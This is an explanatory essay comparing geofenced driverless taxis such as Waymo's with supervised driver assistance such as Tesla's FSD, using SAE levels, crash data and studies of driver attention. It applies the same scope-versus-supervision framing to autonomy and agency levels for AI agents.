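# Narrow Full Autonomy and Broad Partial Autonomy as Rival Product Strategies

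## Scope and supervision: the two choices behind the strategies

Automated driving still sometimes fails, and companies can respond by limiting where the car drives or by requiring a person to supervise it. A driverless taxi in San Francisco has nobody at the wheel, but it stays inside a zone chosen by its operator. A private car with a modern driver-assistance system steers itself along almost any road, but its owner must sit behind the wheel and watch the whole way.

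Narrow full autonomy means tightly limiting what a system may do and where, and removing the human supervisor within those limits. Broad partial autonomy means letting the system act across a wide range of situations and tasks while keeping a person responsible for supervising it or approving what it does. Each strategy combines a choice about scope with a choice about autonomy. Scope is the range of places and conditions in which a system may act, and of tasks and tools it may take on or use. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a human directing, watching or approving it. It is distinct from capability, since a very able system has little autonomy if its maker requires it to ask before every step.

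Makers of AI agents now face the same two choices. An AI agent is an AI model with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Most of the vocabulary for these choices, though, comes from cars.

### Who drives, and where

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard that nearly everyone in the field uses to classify automated driving. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), sets out levels from 0 to 5, which depend on who does two jobs.

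One job is the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, but not choosing the destination. The other is the fallback, which begins when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. Someone or something must then take over the driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. SAE International's 2021 edition treats these as distinct functions because a system that can do all the driving may still be unable to handle its own failure.

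| SAE level | Driving task | Fallback | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; human watches and intervenes | Human | Whatever limits the maker sets |
| 3 | System | Human, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Defined conditions |
| 4 | System | System | Defined conditions |
| 5 | System | System | All conditions in which humans can drive |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here. When a Level 3 system has a problem, it asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system has to handle the problem even if nobody responds. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The standard also allows much cruder outcomes, including stopping in the current lane.

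Except at Level 5, a driving system's level number does not specify where the system can operate. Its operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which it is designed to work. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and type of roadway among the limits an ODD can contain. A geofence, a map boundary outside which the system will not operate, is therefore only one part of an ODD. A taxi inside its geofence may still be outside its ODD if the weather worsens.

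A Level 4 car can thus have a tiny scope. SAE's examples include a feature that finds a parking space by itself inside one designated facility, and a fleet confined to a closed campus. A taxi service that covers a whole city is also Level 4. A Level 2 system that works on nearly every road in a country has a far larger scope than any of these. Reading the levels as a ranking of how advanced or useful a product is would put the parking feature above a car that can help on a drive across a continent.

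Because of this kind of problem, Brad Templeton, a longtime writer on robotic cars, proposed dropping the levels altogether. In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful*, he suggested sorting self-driving vehicles by the roads and conditions they can handle. That would emphasize scope, as a developer of driverless taxis needs, but it would leave out supervised cars, since Templeton reserved his category for vehicles that can run without supervision. Comparing the two strategies therefore requires considering both scope and supervision.

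The levels also describe the role that designers assign to a person, regardless of what that person does. A driver who ignores the road while a driver-assistance feature is running still has the role of driver. The classification therefore does not change with the driver's behavior, and a Level 2 label is not evidence that anyone is watching the road.

### Everything somewhere, something everywhere

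The contrast between the two strategies predates today's products. In 2012, Google staff met large carmakers to discuss building self-driving cars together. Oreskovic and Klayman (2014) reported in *Google, Detroit diverge on road map for self-driving cars* that in one meeting the two sides disagreed on almost everything, from what the car should be able to do to how soon it could reach the market.

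Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who sat on the SAE committee that was drafting the levels, described the split a year after that meeting. He observed that most regulators pictured automation as a gradual transfer of functions from human drivers to ordinary cars. In *Driverless Carts Are Coming Sooner Than Driverless Cars*, Smith (2013) thought this was correct for ordinary cars but could miss a parallel development, small, slow shuttles that kept to a limited area and had no driver at all. Such vehicles were already carrying passengers on fixed routes at bicycle speeds. Their limits made automation easier, because a slow, light vehicle can deal with many awkward situations simply by stopping. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Bryant Walker Smith on April 11, 2014* (2014), he described both kinds of vehicle again, still without the slogans now attached to them.

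The slogans seem to date from 2015, when the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body at the OECD, published the policy study *Automated and Autonomous Driving*. Its principal authors were Smith and Joakim Svensson of Volvo Group. The study describes two incremental paths towards full automation. On the first, "something everywhere", carmakers improve the automation in conventional vehicles so that drivers can hand over more of the work. On the second, "everything somewhere", developers put vehicles on the road with no human driver in a few settings and then add more. "Something" means part of the driving task, and "everything" means all of it. Smith and Svensson admitted that the labels were simplistic.

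On their account, "everything somewhere" begins at Level 4. Their examples from 2015 were mostly modest ones, such as low-speed shuttles, container vehicles in ports and ore trucks in open-air mines. In their sketch of how such a business might grow, a developer starts in good weather, at neighbourhood speeds, on a carefully mapped route within its corporate campus. It then expands to selected streets nearby, then to other towns, then to higher speeds and more types of road. Even a service that worked in many cities and most weather would still be at Level 4 until it could handle everything a human driver can.

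The International Transport Forum study also tied each path to a business model, so "product strategy" is a fair name for them. "Something everywhere" suits a company that sells or leases cars to individuals, and its early customers are likely to be wealthy buyers and fleet operators. "Everything somewhere" suits a service with central ownership, maintenance and dispatch, and its early customers might include people who cannot afford a car or cannot drive one. A private buyer would get little use from a car that could not leave the city centre, but a taxi company can choose which trips to accept.

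The phrases were still in use in 2021, when Tafidis, Farah and colleagues titled a paper *"Everything somewhere" or "something everywhere"* and called the choice "the classic dilemma" of automated vehicles.

### The same choices for AI agents

AI agents need different measures of autonomy and scope from those used for self-driving cars. The most developed proposal for autonomy is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines it as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. The paper describes five levels, each defined by the user's role.

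They illustrate the differences with the same agent and request at every level. The agent can operate a computer's graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator (L1), the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request, perhaps by suggesting search terms or summarising a report. As a collaborator (L2), the user edits a shared plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any moment. As a consultant (L3), the user may not have this direct control. The agent plans and carries out the work, pausing for the user's preferences and corrections. As an approver (L4), the user gets a message only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. As an observer (L5), the user can only read the activity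 log and press an emergency off-switch.

These levels differ from the SAE levels with the same numbers. A human still approves some of an L4 agent's actions, while a Level 4 car can drive without human approval. An L5 agent can have a narrow or broad scope, but a Level 5 car must be able to drive everywhere that people can.

Feng and colleagues use the word "agency" for what an agent is able to do, which in practice depends on its tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody checking it has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In their view, a developer can set autonomy separately from both agency and capability.

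This seems right as a definition, but their own proposals make it somewhat harder to treat autonomy and capability as separate. They would have an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" that cap the level at which an agent may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment. To measure an agent's level, they would put a helper on standby and find the least help the agent needs to pass a set of tasks. A better model would presumably need less help, so its measured level of autonomy would rise with its capability.

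Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that the two dimensions are coupled in regulated settings such as public offices. The more autonomously an agent runs, the fewer chances a person has to correct its mistakes, so whoever deploys it must limit its agency to what the model can handle reliably alone. With more supervision, the agent can be given a wider range of tasks. The law also pushes toward supervision, since the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses.

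They keep the five user roles, with a softer version of the observer, who in their account can step in as well as watch. To these they add five levels of agency:

1. The model reasons and drafts from material that the user supplies, with no tools.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as code in a sandbox, with no access to outside systems.
3. It reads outside sources, such as the web or a database, but changes nothing.
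4. It writes to outside systems in ways that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It takes actions that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Autonomy concerns whether a human must approve an action. Safin and Balta treat whether the action can be undone as a property of the action itself. For example, a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

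They then mark four example configurations on the two axes. The baseline, in which a person pastes in a document and copies the summary out by hand, is low on both. The "supertool" has high agency and low autonomy. It can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a human triggers that step. The "autonomous monitor" has high autonomy and read-only agency, like an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The "transformative agent" is high on both, like one that carries out an entire procurement process and writes to official records as it goes. Safin and Balta consider the transformative agent the most valuable in theory and the hardest to deploy.

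Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues less than the words "coupled" and "independent" suggest. A developer can build an agent with any combination of agency and autonomy, and Safin and Balta's claim is about which combinations are worth using. They support it with curves of equal "operational viability", but they acknowledge that the curves are sketches not based on measurements, so for now only argument supports the coupling. The coupling may also weaken as models become more reliable, since on their account greater reliability makes previously unworkable combinations workable.

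The autonomous monitor recognisably follows the driverless taxi's strategy, and the supertool roughly follows the supervised car's, but the match is loose in two places. A supertool's user starts each action, whereas the driver of a supervised car watches a continuous stream of actions and has to interrupt in time. Agency is also a different measure from scope. Safin and Balta's ladder ranks actions mainly by their consequences, while an ODD mainly limits where and when a car may act. An agent that only pays one supplier's invoices has a very narrow scope but sits at the top of the agency ladder.

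Software developers can often make an agent safer by having it produce a draft instead of taking a final action. A taxi company can't do this because collisions are irreversible, so it can only limit its cars to certain roads, speeds and weather.

### Four systems on the two axes

| System | Scope | Autonomy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless taxi | Narrow: chosen zones and conditions | High: no driver | Narrow full autonomy |
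| Tesla's supervised system | Broad: most roads | Partial: driver must watch throughout | Broad partial autonomy |
| Mail-sorting agent in a public office | Narrow: classify, summarise and forward | High for most items | Narrow full autonomy |
| OpenAI's Operator | Broad: websites in general | Partial: user as collaborator | Broad partial autonomy |

The two cars are the easy cases. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told a group of US senators that Tesla's system is driver assistance that the company hopes will eventually be capable of automated driving. For now, the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

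In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent sorts mail for a public-sector organisation that receives a steady flow of PDFs, emails and receipts. The agent assigns each item to a department, writes a summary and emails it on. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but left that step out of the working version once the classifier was accurate enough. Items on which the classifier has low confidence still go to a person. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible, although nobody can unsend one, because the clerk who receives a misdirected item can catch the error. The designers therefore rely on the recipient instead of an expert who checks every item before it is sent.

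The placement of Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, is the least certain. Feng and colleagues class it as L2, but only in a footnote and without giving reasons. Its wide scope is clearer, since an agent that can use a browser can attempt almost anything people do on the web.

### A taxi that asks for advice

Driverless taxis sometimes send a question to a remote worker when they meet a situation they cannot resolve. This worker seems to be a supervisor, and if so, narrow full autonomy is just partial autonomy with the supervisor outside the car.

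The 2021 edition of SAE's driving automation vocabulary separated remote assistance from remote driving. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair ranked this among the more important changes. A remote assistant supplies information or advice while the car goes on driving, whereas a remote driver performs the driving task from somewhere else. Whether someone is an adviser or a supervisor depends on what happens when they don't respond. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself, so a slow reply causes a delay, but a Level 2 car may hit something if its driver is slow to react.

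A safe stop can still do harm. In December 2025, traffic signals failed across part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its remote staff could handle. Smith told the senators that the waiting cars contributed to gridlock. Waymo had designed for the failure of individual signals but had not considered a somewhat wider outage. The cars needed no human driver under SAE's definitions, but the service still depended on remote staff.

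The five user roles do not cover the remote worker, who helps the system without being its user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a taxi is the passenger, who supervises nothing. Smith offers a better way to place remote workers. He treats the company as the driver, acting partly through its machines and partly through its remote staff. On that view, a call for advice shifts work within the company and passes none of the responsibility for driving to the customer, whereas in a supervised car the customer has to monitor the driving.

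The distinction holds as long as "removing the human" means removing anyone who must notice a failure and act in time to prevent harm. A company can do this and still employ many people whose advice keeps its cars moving. The number of these advisers then limits where and when the service can run.

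## Narrow scope without a driver

Before a company takes the driver out of a car, it needs good evidence that the car can handle whatever it will meet, including its own breakdowns. A company can gather that evidence for part of one city, but not for every road in a country. It can learn the streets in advance, leave out those its software handles badly, keep the fleet parked in bad weather and refuse any trip that would end outside that area. Slow city streets also make it easier to handle a car that can't continue, because stopping there is more likely to inconvenience people than to endanger them.

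Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since opened the service in more than a dozen cities, following much the same steps each time.

### Opening a city

eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas* lists the phases as human-driven mapping, driverless testing, limited access and full public service. San Diego went through all of them between early 2025 and October 2026.

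The first phase needs people at the wheel. SanDiegoVille (2025), a local news site, reported that Waymo began supervised tests in early 2025 and that its cars were mapping routes in San Diego neighbourhoods such as Little Italy, Hillcrest and Balboa Park. The maps record lanes, signals and kerbs, leaving the car's sensors to detect whatever is moving or has changed since. In August 2026 Waymo was about to start the same work in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

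Engineers then compare the system's driving in the new city with a baseline from places where it already works. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company looks for local peculiarities, adjusts the software where necessary, checks the changes on the road and in simulation, and sends them out in a regular software release. Waymo says each new city needs fewer adjustments than the last, though the post gives no figures.

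Next, the specialist gets out of the car. Until then, the company has collected supervised miles, driven with a human responsible for intervening. These miles can make a system look safer than it is, because the human prevents some of the crashes and the company has to judge afterwards whether the car would have avoided them itself. On driverless miles, nobody is responsible for intervening, so a failure has its full effect.

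Waymo's employees are the first passengers. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) describes an engineer in San Francisco who took a driverless car to get coffee and go to work in March 2022. On July 8, 2026, Waymo announced that employees in San Diego, Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa would soon ride without a specialist.

In California the operator also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which authorises pilots and full deployments separately and distinguishes between taxis with and without a driver aboard. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo carry passengers in San Diego and Sacramento and across more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). The area covered by Waymo's filings to the commission then rose from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's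 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) reads the larger number as a sign of what Waymo intends, because the published data don't give the number of trips in each tract. Waymo has said that it will open the new territory gradually.

Waymo began admitting people in San Diego from a waiting list at the start of September, after tens of thousands had signed up there and in Denver and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By October 14, anyone there could download the app and hail a car, as Waymo (2026) announced. The waiting-list phase lasted much longer in Dallas, from February to August 2026, and nearly 150,000 people from the list rode before the service opened to everyone.

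### Widening the limits

Once a zone is running, the operator can add streets, road types, kinds of weather and new vehicles, repeating a shorter version of the same process for each.

Driverless service came late to freeways, where speeds are higher and stopping in a lane is a much worse fallback than on a city street. Electrek reported that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area only after its cars had covered millions of freeway miles. In Dallas, the company described driverless freeway testing as the last step before offering those routes to riders.

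An operator can also narrow the scope again. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026. Its service continued during the pause, though it was slower and smaller. Freeway driving resumed at the end of July, with access returning gradually. Hubbard estimates that Waymo's average weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June, and he links the dip to the pause.

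Denver is the main test of winter weather. Waymo designed its sixth-generation driving system with snowier roads in mind and trained it in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo also goes back to an earlier stage when it introduces a new vehicle. When it began fitting its system to the Hyundai IONIQ 5 in July 2026, it put a specialist back in the car, even though the same system was close to running without one in four new cities.

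Waymo has expanded quickly through these steps. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total. In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and in September it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities in September, and that it reached 15 by the end of October, with 15 more US cities listed as next.

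Its scope is still narrow beside that of a private car. In Nashville, for example, Waymo's service for teenagers covers 50 square miles.

### When the car cannot proceed

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the driving software's request for remote advice to phoning a friend. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that its remote agents do not continuously watch any car or group of cars (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a general pool. The software can use the advice or reject it.

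The staffing fits that description. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at about 70 worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per agent, and nobody could supervise that many moving cars at once the way a driver supervises one. A signal takes around 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and around 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. That delay is tolerable when advising a waiting car but would matter a good deal for steering.

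Some of Waymo's US remote staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a traffic lane, which is the closest its remote agents come to driving. As of February 2026, they had never used this procedure outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they may drive one of its driverless taxis at up to 10 miles per hour, according to its letter to Markey.

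If the link fails or no answer comes in time, the car typically pulls over and may sit there until somebody arrives. At the scene of a shooting in March 2026, a police officer got into a stopped Waymo and drove it out of the way, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies the office asked for refusing to say how often their cars need help. Later data from the California regulator give a partial answer. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which is roughly one every 200 miles or every 25 rides. The true number of exchanges between cars and remote agents may be higher if agents also answer questions while a car keeps moving.

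By a rough calculation, agents have little of this work on an ordinary day. Waymo's fleet was driving just over four million miles a week in February. At California's later rate, that would mean about 20,000 stops a week, or fewer than two an hour for each agent on duty. But the average is a poor guide to staffing because cars in one city tend to get stuck at the same time, as they did when San Francisco's traffic signals failed.

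Human advice can also make matters worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The agents only advise, and the system's ability to reject bad advice is meant to be a safeguard, but it failed in this case.

### The crash record through June 2026

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, it covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 357 fewer in which an airbag deployed. The approximate counts below are calculated from those differences and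 the published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These counts include every such crash in which the taxi hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. They exclude parked taxis because police data also exclude legally parked cars.

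The "expected" column depends on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. Waymo starts with state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then weights the result by location, because human crash rates are higher in dense districts, where a taxi service does much of its driving.

Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that drivers never report 32% of them to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. In both the human and taxi rates, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi fleet's rate is the second kind, so comparing it with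 the first kind would make the taxis look twice as dangerous as they are.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The reduction in airbag-deployment crashes is just as large with no correction.

The 95% figure is imprecise because it is based on only about three crashes. That count is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify injuries as serious, and it leaves a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. One or two late reports would noticeably change the total, but the result would still clearly be a reduction.

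The improvement also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A careful car has less control over whether other vehicles hit it than over whether it hits them.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison of robotaxi and human crashes in July 2026. To address the reporting problem, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi total, whereas Waymo adds missing crashes to the human total.

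The study used the crash reports that federal rules required of companies running highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study excluded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened. The researchers read each of the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 incidents that involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

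Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

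IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate, so the result is very weak evidence about Waymo's safety in Austin. Waymo's later data, covering 21 million miles in the city, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

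San Francisco is more interesting, because the two comparisons use very different human drivers. Each gives a human rate of injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes can explain the gap. In San Francisco its benchmark is more than five times as high, and most of the difference presumably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its taxis drive most. Weighting is fairer in principle, but it makes the headline percentage depend heavily on Waymo's model of local risk. A harsher test compares Waymo's injury rate in San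 Francisco, 0.67, with the lower human figure of 1.27. The taxis' rate is still about half the human rate, although the periods and definitions do not quite match.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the driverless mileage. No other operator released enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, which also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in 2023, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was high for the distance driven. Waymo's good record therefore should not be credited to every company that removes the driver inside a small zone.

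### How much the limits contribute

Neither comparison shows how the cars would perform outside their zones. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo has yet to enter. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data occurred. The cities in Waymo's crash data also get hardly any snow. The evidence therefore does not cover Denver or the freeway routes, although passengers can already ride there.

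Fatal crashes are also too rare to compare. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the lack of fatal crashes in Waymo's record for those years is weak evidence of a lower rate. Even in 271 million miles, they would have only about six. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

Crash counts also miss harms in which nothing touches the taxi, such as when a stalled taxi holds up an ambulance or blocks a junction. They leave out crashes between two other vehicles that swerve around a stopped taxi, because police records omit untouched vehicles too. Driverless taxis also add traffic when they drive empty. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

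Those empty cars also affect the injury figures, because their crashes put fewer people at risk. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were unoccupied, and 81% of the unoccupied cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people in other vehicles and on the street, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports Waymo's reply.

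The effect of the driving software is harder to separate from the effect of the limits around it. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on similar streets in the same counties, which removes part of the advantage of an easy zone. But its mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day, and an operator can still route its fleet around a difficult junction or suspend service in a storm, a choice that people who need to get home do not have. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a rate below that average does not show that the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

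In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars account for little of the gap. A comparison with professional drivers on the same streets would be more revealing, but Waymo says no public data would support one across a wide range of crash types.

Waymo's crash record as its operating limits widened is the best available clue to how much of its safety advantage comes from driving in a small zone. Teoh and colleagues note that an earlier study put the crash rate of Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, 64% below the human rate, and that a later one put Waymo's 55% below it. The latest study puts it 68% below, and they conclude that Waymo has stayed as safe while expanding the conditions in which it drives. The studies used different methods,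 and the oldest predates the driverless service, so the trend is only suggestive. Still, if the small zone had accounted for most of the advantage, the advantage should have shrunk as the zone grew, and so far it has not.

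## Wide scope with a responsible driver

A carmaker can let customers use a supervised system on a road before the system is reliable there, because the driver is supposed to notice and take over if the software misreads a junction or misses a stopped truck. Tesla can therefore sell one system for nearly every road in a country while it still makes mistakes, as long as drivers catch enough of them. Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, so the company prepares each city for months.

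### What the car does and what the driver must do

Tesla calls the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of safety evidence prepared for European regulators, FSD keeps the car in its lane, changes lanes, merges, takes highway exits, responds to traffic lights, handles roundabouts, and turns at intersections. It covers the surroundings with eight cameras and plans the car's path with a neural network trained on examples of human driving.

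The driver has to watch the road the whole time, judge whether the system should be on, and take over immediately when something goes wrong. Tesla therefore classes FSD as Level 2. A much better version would still be Level 2 if Tesla kept telling drivers to watch the road.

A cabin camera and a torque sensor in the steering wheel monitor the driver. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and then an instruction to take over immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. Unlike a driverless taxi's fallback, this stop is triggered only by an unresponsive driver, so if the software misses a hazard, the driver has to act.

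Tesla has asked European regulators to loosen the rules that tie FSD's driving to driver monitoring. One request would let FSD begin a lane change even if the monitoring system had just warned the driver to pay attention. Another would let it begin one without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided the camera can see the driver.

Tesla says the driver is fully responsible for supervising the car and intervening. Germany's transport ministry agrees, and for that reason it called the name Full Self-Driving misleading. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, though Tesla still promises on its German sales page that the car drives "almost anywhere" under supervision. In the United States it keeps the old name and costs $99 a month. Whatever a maker or ministry says about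 liability, a court can still find the company partly to blame if its design or advertising encouraged drivers to stop watching.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of June, 56% more than a year earlier. The count includes people who paid once upfront but excludes free trials. By the end of September it had reached 1.74 million, and more than 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* on Tencent's news site. Tesla's second-quarter filing gives no exact figure for supervised mileage, only a chart whose scale runs to 12 billion miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the total had passed 8.2 billion miles by February 2026.

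### Why sell it before it is finished

A company that relies on drivers to supervise its system can offer it to many people at once. Someone in a small town that no taxi operator plans to enter can use FSD today. Tesla recorded about a third as many signs of driver fatigue per highway mile with FSD as in manual driving, which is consistent with FSD making long trips less tiring. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). Judging by subscription numbers, many people will pay for this kind of convenience. But drivers can't read or sleep because they have to watch the whole way, and the product doesn't help people who can't drive.

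Wide use also supplies varied data. In the first ten months of 2025, Teslas with the company's Hardware 4 computer drove 1.9 billion supervised miles in North America, including 82 million on minor local roads. The total is about seven times the driverless mileage in Waymo's whole crash comparison. Cars used this widely will meet odd junctions and bad weather that a fleet in a few cities might take years to find, and customers pay for the cars and supervise them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data, up from an earlier figure of 6 billion, Electrek reported. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, so Tesla probably gets the least data from the conditions in which they trust it least.

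The strategy depends most on the claim that the driver will cover the rare cases the software gets wrong. A little arithmetic shows why. If the catch rate is the share of the system's dangerous errors that the driver stops, then

crashes from system errors per mile = dangerous errors per mile × (1 − catch rate).

Better software can fail to make the road safer if drivers pay less attention as it improves. To use invented numbers, suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and drivers miss one error in 1,000, so there is one crash per million miles. If engineers cut the error rate to one every 10,000 miles, but drivers relax and miss one error in 100, the crash rate stays the same.

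### Whether drivers keep watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and do whatever the designers could not automate. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to this role. Even a motivated person struggles to keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, and operators need them most when they take over, because by then something has usually gone wrong.

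Studies of drivers suggest that the problem persists in cars. It could be milder there, because more happens on a road than on a control panel and a driver has a strong personal reason to avoid a crash.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep at least one hand on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of the highway driving and marked when drivers handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did something similar.

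Volvo changed the software twice during the trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into groups of 10, 10 and 9. All three groups were distracted more with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. In the first two groups, distraction with the system on rose in the second half of the month. Drivers in the last group were distracted for more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

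The most distracted group was the only one with Volvo's newer reminders, which changed color and intensified if the driver ignored them. This is poor evidence that the reminders backfired, because the researchers had recruited those nine drivers for their heavy highway use and had stressed the system's benefits in training, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limits.

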